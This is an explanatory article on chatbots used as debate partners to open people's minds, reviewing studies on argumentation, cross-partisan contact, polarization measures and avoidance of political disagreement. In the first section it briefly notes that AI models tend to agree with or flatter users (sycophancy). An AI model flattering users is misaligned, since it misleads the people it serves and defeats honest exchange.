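# AI-mediated open-mindedness exercises for democratic societies, and the barriers to running them at scale

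## What is an AI-mediated open-mindedness exercise?

An open-mindedness exercise is a structured argument or discussion meant to make people more receptive to views they oppose, whether or not they change their own. A familiar form is the classroom debate, in which a teacher assigns each student a side. In an AI-mediated exercise, a chatbot acts as an AI dialogue partner, meaning that it argues against the participant.

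A session usually lasts less than half an hour and runs inside an online survey. Suppose a woman joins one on voting by mail. She first rates, from 0 to 100, how far she agrees that every US voter should be free to vote by mail, and answers 85. She also rates, from 1 to 7, whether people who disagree with her have good reasons, and answers 2. Then she types that nurses and shift workers can't always get to a polling place. The chatbot grants the point about shifts, but replies that voting at home lacks the guaranteed privacy of a voting booth, so a husband could look over his wife's shoulder as she fills in her ballot. She answers that this is already a crime. The chatbot agrees, but says that nobody else would see it, and asks whether longer opening hours at polling places would serve nurses just as well. She replies that they would for some nurses, but not for people who can't leave the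 house. After a few more rounds, she answers the opening questions again. She now rates her agreement at 83, and her rating of the other side's reasons has risen from 2 to 4.

The exchange is invented, but researchers have used this format. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to imagine an outspoken acquaintance airing an opinion at a party, and to argue back. Voting by mail was one of the topics. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, led each person through up to three rounds, each on a different sub-topic. A round consisted of an argument, a response to the chatbot's rebuttal and a wrap-up. The chatbot asked people to expand on short or vague answers, and at the end it commented on their arguments and offered a question to reflect on. The median conversation took 16.3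 minutes. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) let people pick their own issue, describe their position and correct a machine-written summary of it before the chatbot replied.

The woman in the example argued for what she already believed, which researchers call pro-attitudinal advocacy. If the instructions had told her to argue against voting by mail, as a devil's advocate would, that would have been counter-attitudinal advocacy. In both cases, the designers must tell the chatbot which position to hold, because AI models tend to agree with their users or flatter them (sycophancy).

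### Opening a mind, changing it, correcting it

The woman's opinion of voting by mail moved only two points on a 100-point scale, but she came away thinking better of her opponents' reasons. The session worked if the aim was to open her mind, but more or less failed if the aim was to change her opinion. A third possible aim is to correct a false belief. This applies only to questions of fact, such as how many mailed ballots go missing. Nobody can settle whether voting by mail is a good policy in the same way.

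Researchers have not always distinguished these aims. Earlier work on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, called posters "open-minded" if they changed their original view. Farag, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, used the word for people who become more accepting of the opposite view without necessarily adopting it. Everyday usage covers both, and arguably it should, because someone who finds every opponent reasonable but never changes their mind in response to evidence is not obviously open-minded. Still, the two aims need different measures. Zhu and colleagues count a shift toward the other side's position as a reduction in polarization. Carlson (2026), in *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?*, lists the same kind of shift among the risks, arguing that constructive dialogue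 seeks mutual understanding and not persuasion.

Belief correction has produced some of the best-known results with chatbots. Carlson cites an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which three conversational turns with an AI cut people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to arguments about values, because the experiment dealt with a specific claim that evidence can count against. It also measured how strongly people believed the claim, not what they thought of others who believe it.

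### An early test of opening without persuading

Farag and colleagues set out to build a chatbot that would make people more open-minded, and began by having humans play its part. Five postgraduate students held 183 typed conversations about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination with volunteers who believed they were talking to a machine. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz design, and the hidden humans "wizards". In each conversation, the wizard had 15 to 20 minutes to help the participant understand the other perspective, and was told not to try to change the participant's mind.

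The wizards drew on stored arguments, mostly from the debate website Kialo, with 5,384 on veganism and about 2,000 on each of the other topics. After each message from the participant, software showed the wizard the fifty stored arguments closest to it in wording. The wizards used stored arguments in about two thirds of their replies, but they rewrote three quarters of those they picked. Only a fifth of their picks came from the software's top ten suggestions. They also had a list of hedges and acknowledgements ("It could be argued...") to soften their replies. Such wording, which signals openness to the other person's view, is called conversational receptiveness.

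The team measured open-mindedness with a questionnaire borrowed from *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, a psychological study by Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues. Participants in that study tended to assume that their opponents lacked good reasons, and thought better of them after reading arguments for the opposing position. A vegan, for instance, rated on a seven-point scale whether non-vegans have good reasons for their choice, and answered six more items on whether non-vegans are unintelligent, irrational, ignorant, unethical, immoral or of bad moral character. The team's participants completed the questionnaire before and after the conversation.

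Participants in 120 of the wizards' conversations answered the questions on both occasions. On the "good reasons" item, 36% moved toward their opponents, 12% moved away and just over half did not change. The average gain was 0.35 of a point, compared with 0.08 among 50 people who had chatted with a bot about their holidays instead, a statistically significant difference. Judgements of opponents' morals and intelligence barely differed between the two groups. Farag and colleagues point out that these judgements had less room to improve, because 31% of participants already strongly rejected the idea that their opponents had low morals before the conversation, while only 15% strongly agreed that their opponents had good reasons.

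The actual chatbots did less well. The team tested one bot that drew on the Kialo arguments and another that drew on Wikipedia, in 150 conversations each. Both produced a gain of about 0.22 on "good reasons", not significantly above the holiday chat, though people found the argument bot clearer and more engaging. In one vaccination conversation, the Wikipedia bot replied that it knew nothing about COVID-19 and switched to typhoid, yet the participant's opinion of the other side's reasons still rose. This is reason to be a little suspicious of the measure. The missing answers are another, since people who disliked the conversation may have been the most likely to skip the second questionnaire. The team also did not check whether the gains lasted beyond the session.

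The study does support its initial distinction between persuading people and opening their minds. Participants' ratings of how persuasive a wizard had been were only weakly related to how far their minds had opened (a correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match), and their enjoyment was unrelated to it (0.01). The bots are now outdated, and researchers have since run the exercise with far more capable models.

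### Partner, coach and mediator

An AI can also support disagreement without arguing. Carlson, writing for the Constructive Dialogue Institute, a US non-profit that produces dialogue training for colleges, separates the roles by what the AI contributes. A conversation partner generates arguments and rebuttals. A coach works with one person in private, setting exercises and giving feedback on technique. In the voting-by-mail example, a coach might ask the woman for the most generous reading of her opponent's worry about privacy. A mediator works with two or more people who disagree, and in the same example might point out that both want ballots to stay secret. The main subject here is the conversation partner. Coaches and mediators matter mainly to the question of how such exercises could reach large numbers of people.

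Carlson considers it the riskiest of these roles and advises colleges to begin with coaches, because a partner realistic enough to be useful may also be persuasive enough to shift beliefs. The roles can overlap. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, used a chatbot that took no side on any issue and asked people open questions about the limits of their own knowledge, which makes it closer to a coach than to an opponent.

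### What the questionnaires measure

Most political experiments use the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 to 100 degrees. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, tells respondents that ratings above 50 mean warm and favorable feelings, ratings below 50 mean unfavorable ones, and 50 means neither. In its in-person and telephone interviews, the average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 degrees in 1978 to 26 in 2024, according to *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), an article on the political science website Good Authority. The article warns against interpreting such ratings as hatred. It adds that people rating a "party" may be thinking more of its leaders than of its ordinary voters, and that people who complete the survey on their own rate the opposite party 6 to 8 degrees lower than those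 who answer an interviewer.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The usual score, as the University of Arizona describes it, is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the opposing party. Someone who rates their own party's supporters at 75 degrees on a feeling thermometer and the other party's at 25 has a gap of 50. The gap shrinks to 45 if the rating of the other side rises to 30 or if the rating of their own side falls to 70, though few people would call the second change a success. Partly for this reason, Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, look only at ratings of the other side. They also found that thermometer ratings correlated only weakly (below 0.30) with social distance, meaning how far people want to avoid the other party's supporters in social and working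 life. A warmer rating is therefore poor evidence that someone would welcome an opponent as a colleague. Zhu and colleagues leave parties out of their main measure and compare how people judge those who agree and those who disagree with them on the issue at hand.

Positions on a policy also go on a scale from 0 to 100, and distance from the midpoint of 50 shows how extreme a position is. Issue polarization is high when positions are far from the midpoint or far from each other. Moving from 80 to 70, or from 20 to 30, cuts the distance from the midpoint from 30 to 20. Kim and colleagues count movement toward the side opposite a person's starting side as moderation, so someone who goes from 60 to 40 scores as 20 points more moderate, even though both positions are 10 points from the midpoint. They also ask people where they think Democrats and Republicans stand on the issue. The distance between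 those two guesses is perceived issue polarization, which can fall even if nobody's own position changes.

Other questionnaires measure habits of thought. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs and knowledge may be wrong or incomplete. Mahjabin and Baten measured it by averaging people's agreement, on a seven-point scale, with six statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". Cognitive empathy means understanding another person's point of view, rather than sharing their feelings. Zhu and colleagues measured it both as a "state", which reflects the conversation just finished, and as a "trait", a lasting disposition to take other perspectives. They could measure state empathy only after the conversation, because it refers to that conversation.

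All of these measures rely on self-reports, and few people care to describe themselves as closed-minded. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested behavior instead, on the same topics that Farag and colleagues had used. They asked people to write reasons an opponent might give, then showed those reasons to people who held the opposing view and did not know the writers' positions. On the main criterion, a reason passed if these readers agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason from their own side. Between 54% and 71% of reasons passed, depending on the topic. People who passed thought better of their opponents, but on Brexit the difference was slight. There, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. A better score on a questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee that someone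 could state the other side's case.

### How to read the results

An experiment needs a control group, people who go through everything except the part being tested. Ratings can drift upward merely because people answer the same question twice or guess what the researchers hope to see. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some participants spent five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican, while others spent five minutes debating cats against dogs with the same model in the same interface. If participants were assigned at random, any difference between the groups must come from the content of the chat. Zhu and colleagues instead had their comparison group write essays alone, so they can't separate the effect of an AI opponent from the effect of any back-and-forth.

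Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. This stops them from searching through dozens of results afterwards and presenting a lucky one as what they had predicted. Brand and colleagues, for example, had predicted that people who often discussed a topic with opponents would be better at stating the opposing case. They found no support for this, and on one criterion the veganism data pointed the other way. Results outside the filed plan count as exploratory and are reasons to run another study.

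Effect size says how large a difference is. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around their average:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If d = 0.3, the average treated person scores 0.3 standard deviations above the control average. Assuming scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, that is higher than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% for the average control person. The two groups still overlap heavily, so a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen control person only about 58% of the time.

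In Bankert and Zingher's survey, partisans rated the other side's supporters at 24 degrees on average on a feeling thermometer, with a standard deviation of 22. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would raise that average by about 6.6 degrees, to roughly 31, still well below the neutral point of 50.

An effect size also depends on which standard deviation a study divides by. In Mahjabin and Baten's experiment, the treated group gained 0.26 points of humility and the control group 0.07, a difference of 0.19. They report an effect size of 0.46 (Hedges' g, a close relative of d), which corresponds to dividing by the standard deviation of people's changes, about 0.4 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of their starting scores, 0.76 points, gives about 0.25.

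## What do people gain from arguing with someone who disagrees?

An AI dialogue partner takes the place of a human opponent, so its value depends partly on what people gain from arguing with each other. Researchers have found that people often reason better when they argue, and sometimes dislike their political opponents less after talking with them. The evidence on reasoning is stronger, but most of it comes from puzzles with a correct answer.

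### Why people reason badly alone

People reasoning alone mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe, a habit known as confirmation bias, and they settle for weak ones. This is puzzling if the purpose of reasoning is to help individuals reach better conclusions. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that people evolved the ability to reason mainly because it let them persuade others and judge other people's attempts to persuade them. They call this the argumentative theory of reasoning.

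People depend on information from others, who may be mistaken or lying. According to the theory, they therefore check whether a speaker is trustworthy and whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from something they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. The chatbot in the voting-by-mail example did this by starting from the woman's belief that ballots should be secret.

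If reasoning evolved for arguing with others, its apparent faults make sense. A speaker who wants to persuade needs reasons for only one side, and gains little by perfecting them in advance, because a partner's objections will show which ones need work. Listeners have to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead them. Two people who disagree can therefore examine a question more thoroughly than either would alone, even if neither is trying to be fair.

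Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent and hard to check, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that theirs could look like a "just so story". In response, they predict that people judge others' arguments well and reason best in discussions, which researchers can test today. If these predictions are correct, argument is useful whether or not the evolutionary account is right.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people go too easy on their own arguments. They asked 237 Americans to solve five logic problems and explain each answer. Participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly swapped the answers, so that a participant's own answer and explanation appeared to be a stranger's. Just under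 half of the participants did not notice. Of these, 56% rejected the argument they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers, so they were not rejecting arguments indiscriminately. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the rejection rate was 58%.

An article in the science magazine Discover, also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, noted that the analysis left out everyone who spotted the trick, and that these people tended to be better at the problems. Some of those who missed it may not have been paying attention, but inattention alone would not explain why they rejected more of their bad arguments than of their good ones.

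### The four-card problem

The best-known evidence that groups reason better comes from the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

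Most people choose A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7. An odd number on the back of the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the back of the 7. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break it, because a vowel would fit the rule and the rule doesn't cover consonants, which also makes the K irrelevant. People miss the 7 because they look for cards that could confirm the rule and overlook one that could refute it.

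Only about 10% of people solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, alone, but Mercier and Sperber report that about 80% succeed in groups. Groups did less well online in *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), where people answered alone, discussed the task in a group chat for a few minutes and then answered again. Among 482 groups of paid online workers, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 32%. Among 18 groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. The team also discarded 160 chats that were too short, of poor quality or had too few active participants, so the figures describe groups that took the discussion seriously.

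In 44% of the groups that ended up with the correct answer, no member had found it alone, so the cleverest member telling everyone else the answer can't explain every success. One member may see why the 4 is useless while another sees why the 7 matters. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), which draws on the same chats, also concludes that groups do more than spread their best answer.

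A good argument can change people's minds even when they can't tell how confident the person making it is. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave 42 students in Paris three problems that people often get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The students then read an earlier participant's argument for a right or wrong answer, printed on paper so that the participant's confidence couldn't influence them. When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched to it 45% of the time. No student with a right answer switched to a wrong one.

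The size of the gain depends on the puzzle. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) points out that the groups in *DeliData* received the abstract version of Wason's rule, and that people perform differently when the rule describes a familiar situation or a social obligation. In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve the task and to estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Most underestimated the benefit of discussion, and so did specialists.

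Arguing about politics may be useful practice, even though political questions rarely have an answer that one person can demonstrate to everyone else. Mercier and Sperber cite research in which people who had debated a topic used better arguments afterwards.

### Debating an assigned side

Teachers often assign sides in a classroom debate so that students have to research a position they might not have chosen. The assignment can also change students' opinions. Lilly (2012) reports in *Assigned Positions for In-Class Debates Influence Student Opinions* that after debates in a large environmental science course, students' opinions closely matched their assigned sides. To find out whether the assignment was responsible, Lilly studied 132 students, starting before they received their sides, and concluded that the assignment influenced their opinions.

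According to *Polarized speech* (2022), an article on the science news site Phys.org, Peter Schwardmann and colleagues found that even competitive debaters persuaded themselves that their randomly assigned side was right, including when it contradicted their own beliefs. The researchers rewarded debaters at two international competitions for truthful answers. Before the debate began, debaters' factual beliefs had already shifted toward their side, and they had become more willing to donate to charities that matched it. The debate itself did not bring the two sides closer together. This casts some doubt on the idea that hearing the other side changes minds, although competitive debaters are trying to convince judges and not each other.

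Students can be drawn toward the side they are assigned to argue, which can be useful if it opposes their own view. Zhu and colleagues cite classroom experiments in which playing devil's advocate made students' opinions less polarized. Students who defend what they already believe tend to interpret the evidence in their own favor. *Debate as an educational tool* (2013) describes a similar pattern among 63 debaters, whose confidence in an opinion weakened only if they had argued against it. It nevertheless concludes from a review of the research that debating probably won't polarize people.

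All of this concerns opinions and shows little about how students feel toward their opponents. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) measured both in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. They randomly assigned 203 students to argue for their own side or the opposite side on issues such as abortion law. In some sessions, students prepared for 25 minutes and then debated a fellow student in an anonymous chat. In others, they only wrote down their arguments. Other students later judged who had argued better and who was pretending. To win the larger reward, a participant had to argue better and seem sincere.

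Students who wrote in favor of the side they opposed felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer toward people who disagreed with them, but the researchers could not detect this effect a few weeks later. Students who debated for the side they opposed still felt 0.37 standard deviations warmer at that point. Both groups also moved toward the side they had argued for, and some of that movement lasted. Whether they won made no difference.

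These results don't establish that a live opponent makes the warmth last, because the researchers ran all the debates first and the writing sessions afterwards instead of assigning students to one or the other at random. Only 52 students attended the writing sessions, and about half of them argued for the opposite side. A study with so few people can easily miss a real effect.

### Talking with supporters of the other party

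Research on political conversations draws more on intergroup contact theory, which holds that people become less prejudiced against a group after meeting its members under favorable conditions. The psychologist Gordon Allport named four: equal status, cooperation, common goals and support from authorities. According to Kim and colleagues, reviews suggest that contact usually reduces prejudice, but few researchers have randomly assigned people to contact and then followed them for months.

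Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats and Republicans who did not know each other for video calls that typically lasted about 12 minutes. In their first experiment, 478 people talked about their idea of a perfect day. The researchers told about half of them that their partner supported the opposing party and did not mention party to the others. Everyone had the same topic and the same kind of partner, so the experiment isolated the effect of knowing that their partner supported the other party.

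People who knew they were talking with a supporter of the other party later rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer than people who did not know (d = 0.34). Santoro and Broockman equate this difference with undoing more than two decades of rising affective polarization. Three months later, the effect had disappeared (d = −0.02). The conversation also did not improve any of nine outcomes related to democracy, such as unwillingness to vote for a candidate of one's own party who violates democratic norms.

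The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs explained what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about the opposing one. The perfect-day conversation again produced warmer ratings (d = 0.41), but neither political topic had a statistically significant effect. People who praised their own party felt much less listened to (d = −0.67).

Conversations in which people criticized the other party went better than those in which they praised their own. The critical conversations lasted about 18 minutes, compared with 14 for the other topics, and afterwards people considered it more important to talk across party lines (d = 0.37). In many recordings, participants agreed with their partner's criticisms of their own party.

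Santoro and Broockman suggest that discussing disagreements can cancel out the benefits of contact. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people already expect opponents to disagree with them, so they learn little new from disagreement. However, participants in Santoro and Broockman's experiment compared parties rather than policies, so it does not show that arguing about a policy is useless. Santoro and Broockman accept that the focus on party identity may have been the problem. They avoided single issues because ordinary Democrats and Republicans often agree on them.

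Other experiments suggest that political topics can work. Rossiter and Carlson had Democrats and Republicans discuss the result of the 2020 election, and hostility still fell, with the drop lasting at least three days. In *Anonymous Cross-Party Conversations Can Decrease Political Polarization*, researchers paid Democrats and Republicans to discuss politics on a mobile chat platform. Polarization had fallen when they measured attitudes again several days later, in what looked like an unrelated health survey so that participants would be less likely to guess its purpose. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which one conversation still had an effect after three months.

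These experiments compare people before and after a conversation, or with and without one, and show less about what happens during it. In *Affective Depolarization and Democratic Resilience in Anonymous Cross-Partisan Conversations*, Weintraub, Mitchell, Hamilton and Yu (2026) analyzed 319 unfacilitated conversations among 794 people. They used a language model to label 14,156 turns and had humans check its labels. Friendly behavior was more common than hostile behavior. Curiosity tended to appear early, and people who showed it were more likely to later reveal their political identity or something personal. Social distance tended to shrink after people had treated their differences as normal or expressed surprise at how much they had in common. These are associations, and curious people might have warmed to their opponents anyway. The findings fit Santoro and Broockman's suspicion that discovering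 similarities is what helps, and they suggest that people can discover them without hiding their differences.

### When people only read the other side

Hearing from opponents without talking to them can backfire. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) offered regular Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and advocacy groups on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

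Zhu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that online exchanges between partisans often increase polarization, but it did not require participants to talk with anyone. A Republican who read a Democratic senator's post could think of an objection, but the senator was unlikely to answer it. According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, such a reader is much like someone reasoning alone, who easily finds objections that nobody tests. In a conversation, the other person can answer the objection, concede part of it or put the point differently.

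This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because none of the participants had a conversation instead. What people read may matter as much as whether they can reply. Politicians and commentators often write to rally their own supporters. Stanley and colleagues' participants thought better of their opponents after just reading the opponents' reasons, and the Paris students corrected their answers after reading a single printed argument.

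The Twitter result also may not generalize because regular Twitter users are not typical of the public, and the study's main result concerned political positions, not feelings toward opponents. Ro'ee Levy ran a comparable experiment on Facebook in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), offering people news outlets from the other side. Participants came to view the opposing party less negatively, but their political opinions did not measurably change. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, found no evidence of backlash in three large survey experiments. Passive exposure therefore seems unreliable but not generally harmful.

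### When argument helps

Argument can improve people's reasoning only if they disagree. Mercier and Sperber point out that when members of a group already agree, each contributes more reasons for the shared view and nobody challenges those reasons, so the group becomes more extreme. When members disagree, discussion often brings their views closer together.

People also need a reason to care whether an argument is good. Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment in which students heard strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam. Students who would have to sit the exam responded much more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

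Even then, confidence can outweigh good reasons. Trouche, Sander and Mercier review an earlier experiment in which people solved easy math problems in pairs. The more confident person was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs settled on the wrong answer. They also cite research in which people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

Reducing hostility requires different conditions. Zhu and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that anonymous messaging between partisans reduces hostility only if people are civil and disagree only mildly. They cite research on British voters that found conversations with the other side helped less when the two people disagreed. Allport's four conditions seem less essential, at least for a short-lived effect, because Santoro and Broockman's calls may have met only one of them, equal status.

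These demands conflict, because people reason better with someone who disagrees but warm more readily to someone with whom they find common ground. A useful opponent therefore has to hold a different position while conceding good points and noticing where the two sides agree. Such partners are hard to find. Kim and colleagues note that matching people by how much they disagree is expensive and often leaves many without a partner. Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to their first experiment, of whom 986 entered the online conversation room and 478 began a conversation.

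## Why do people avoid political disagreement, and does an AI partner help?

Even when a suitable opponent is available, many people would rather not argue about politics. Some expect the conversation to be unpleasant. Others see little point in it because they assume the other side is closed-minded or despises people like them. Researchers have found that people tend to exaggerate both the unpleasantness and the other side's closed-mindedness or contempt. An AI partner could spare people the unpleasantness, but it might not change how they see human opponents.

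### How many people avoid the subject

Wald, Kardas and Epley (2024), in *Misplaced Divides?*, asked 198 people at a laboratory in Chicago whether they would flatly refuse to discuss any of nine topics, including abortion, gun control and belief in God. Nearly half (94) named at least one, but this group ruled out fewer than three topics on average. In an online survey, the researchers described a conversation study to 400 people. They asked some whether they would rather discuss a political topic with someone who agreed or disagreed with them, and asked others which partner they would recommend to a friend or relative. Overall, 69% picked the partner who agreed, though neither this figure nor the Chicago one is a national estimate.

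Disagreement itself may put people off more than a controversial topic does. The University of Basel's *Why we talk to people who think differently* describes early results from studies in which people were no less willing to engage with differing opinions when the topic was politically controversial, and in one study they were more willing. These results are compatible with those of Wald and colleagues, who compared agreeing with disagreeing partners and used only divisive topics.

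### Expecting the worst from a conversation

The first of Wald and colleagues' three experiments measured what people expect. The researchers asked 450 people online for their opinions on the nine topics, then told each to imagine discussing one topic for ten minutes with a stranger who, by random assignment, either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants predicted how enjoyable, awkward, informative and hostile the conversation would be, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The average was 6.9 for an agreeing stranger and 3.4 for a disagreeing one.

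Participants also rated how hard they would try to avoid or discuss the topic, from −5 (avoid) to 5 (discuss). The average was −1.5 with a disagreeing stranger and 0.3 with an agreeing one, and people's more negative expectations of talking with someone who disagreed statistically accounted for this difference. People had hardly any interest in discussing the topic even with an agreeing stranger, so fear of disagreement can't be the only obstacle, and reducing it may not be enough to make people want to talk about politics.

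To compare expectations with reality, the researchers had the 198 people in Chicago talk in pairs for ten minutes. Some learned beforehand that their partner agreed with them, some that their partner disagreed, and some learned nothing about their partner's opinion. In the disagreement group, the researchers chose the topic on which the pair disagreed most. Participants predicted how the conversation would go and rated it afterwards.

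All three groups had better conversations than they had predicted. The gap was largest among people who knew they disagreed (d = 1.80), smaller among those who didn't know their partner's opinion (d = 1.19), and smallest among those who knew they agreed (d = 0.65). The conversations went about equally well in all three groups, and very few people had a bad experience.

Pairs who disagreed still discussed their assigned topic. Two assistants watched recordings of 90 conversations and found that these pairs spent an average of 6.7 minutes on it, slightly more than the 5.9 minutes spent by pairs who agreed. The assistants saw almost no hostility, and they heard more agreement than disagreement even from pairs who disagreed. For example, two people who give opposite answers to a survey question on gun control may both want to keep guns away from violent people, and they may discover this only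 by talking.

### Why talking went better than listening

The third experiment, with 216 people on Zoom, tested whether the conversation itself made the difference. Some pairs talked for as long as they liked. In other pairs, each person recorded a video explaining their position and then watched their partner's. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, by people who disagreed with their partner.

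| | Conversation: expected | Conversation: actual | Videos: expected | Videos: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much they liked their partner | 5.12 | 8.04 | 5.29 | 6.07 |
| How much they thought their partner liked them | 4.45 | 7.24 | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| How connected they felt | 3.63 | 6.65 | 3.58 | 3.96 |
| How similar their opinions seemed | 2.18 | 5.69 | 2.07 | 2.80 |
| How far they thought their partner held false beliefs | 4.24 | 2.16 | 4.31 | 4.38 |

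People expected watching a partner's video to be about as pleasant as talking with the partner, because their predictions depended on whether the partner agreed with them. Watching an opponent's video was somewhat more pleasant than they had feared, but talking with an opponent was much better still (d = 1.18) and as pleasant as talking with someone who agreed.

Wald and colleagues attribute the advantage of conversations over videos to cooperation. People who respond to each other come across common ground, whereas someone speaking to a camera states a position. The assistants who watched the recordings rated how much agreement people expressed on a scale from 0 to 5, and disagreeing pairs averaged 3.2 in conversations and 0.8 in videos. Time may also explain some of the advantage, because disagreeing pairs talked for about ten minutes, while their two videos together lasted just over four.

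Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment left open whether being able to reply matters. In this study, it affected how people felt about an opponent but had no detectable effect on their opinions. People who disagreed with their partner gave more moderate answers after both formats. Part of that shift probably doesn't reflect a real change of opinion, because the researchers picked topics on which people held especially strong views, and extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer again.

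After talking with an opponent, people judged the opponent's position to be more moderate than it was. They rated it 1.75 on average on a scale that ran to 5, while the opponents rated themselves 2.84. People had also guessed too low before they talked, so the conversation wasn't the only cause.

The participants were all strangers having a single conversation, and they knew that researchers were recording them, so they may have been more polite than they would be at home. Wald and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how such conversations would go among friends or relatives, or if people had them repeatedly. For ethical reasons, the researchers also left out topics that participants in Chicago had refused to discuss, so the results provide little evidence about the subjects people most want to avoid.

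Still, the experiments offer a good explanation of why the fear persists. People find out how a conversation goes only by having it, so those who avoid political opponents never have the experience that would correct their expectations. They talk with like-minded people more often, and learn fairly accurately what those conversations are like.

### Fear of one's own side

Political allies might disapprove of a person's views, as opponents might. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, found that people overestimate how harshly their political peers would judge them for changing their minds. Fear of this judgment leads people to censor themselves, according to PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs*.

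The fear is exaggerated but not baseless. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* discusses 11 studies by Hussein and Wheeler, who found that Americans approve of open-mindedness in the abstract but think less well of someone who listens to the other party. Earlier research, they argue, asked about opposing views without drawing attention to who held them. Once people picture an actual Republican or Democrat as the source, they disapprove. A Democrat who has coffee with a Republican to hear the case against voting by mail may therefore lose a little standing among other Democrats, even if the conversation is pleasant.

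### A false picture of the other side

People may also refuse a conversation because they think it would be pointless. Petrova (2026), in *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals*, describes research by the psychologist André Mata and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. The first two studies asked 198 people in Portugal and 402 in Sweden, among other things, how willing they were to listen to contrary opinions. Across the research, which involved 1,320 people according to RexMolón's *Los votantes subestiman la apertura mental de sus rivales políticos*, voters considered their rivals far less open-minded than those rivals considered themselves. When people learned that their opponents were more open than they had assumed, they became more willing to talk across party lines.

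This result comes from comparing people's guesses with their opponents' self-reports, so if everyone overstates their own openness, the pessimists are partly right. Wald and colleagues' experiments provide some independent support, because participants who met an opponent found the conversation less hostile than they had expected. People who are more willing to talk may still not do so, because a conversation also requires time and a partner.

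People also misjudge how anxious their opponents are. Minson's *Just listen* reports that people expect their opponents to feel much more anxious about a conversation than they do themselves. They believe that their own views are sound and that their opponents will be embarrassed when someone exposes the flaws in theirs. Their opponents believe the same about them. In Minson's experiments, people with this bias were willing to bet money that they would win an argument.

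*Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Muhammad Ehab Rasul and colleagues that included about 2,700 Americans. Both Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how much the other side despised them. Psychologists use the term meta-perceptions for beliefs about how another group views one's own. People who followed the other side's news media tended to feel more connected to that side, and those who felt more connected tended to assume that it viewed them more favorably.

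Rasul and colleagues interpret this as a reason to broaden one's news diet, but the causation could run the other way. Someone who already thinks conservatives respect them will find conservative news easier to watch.

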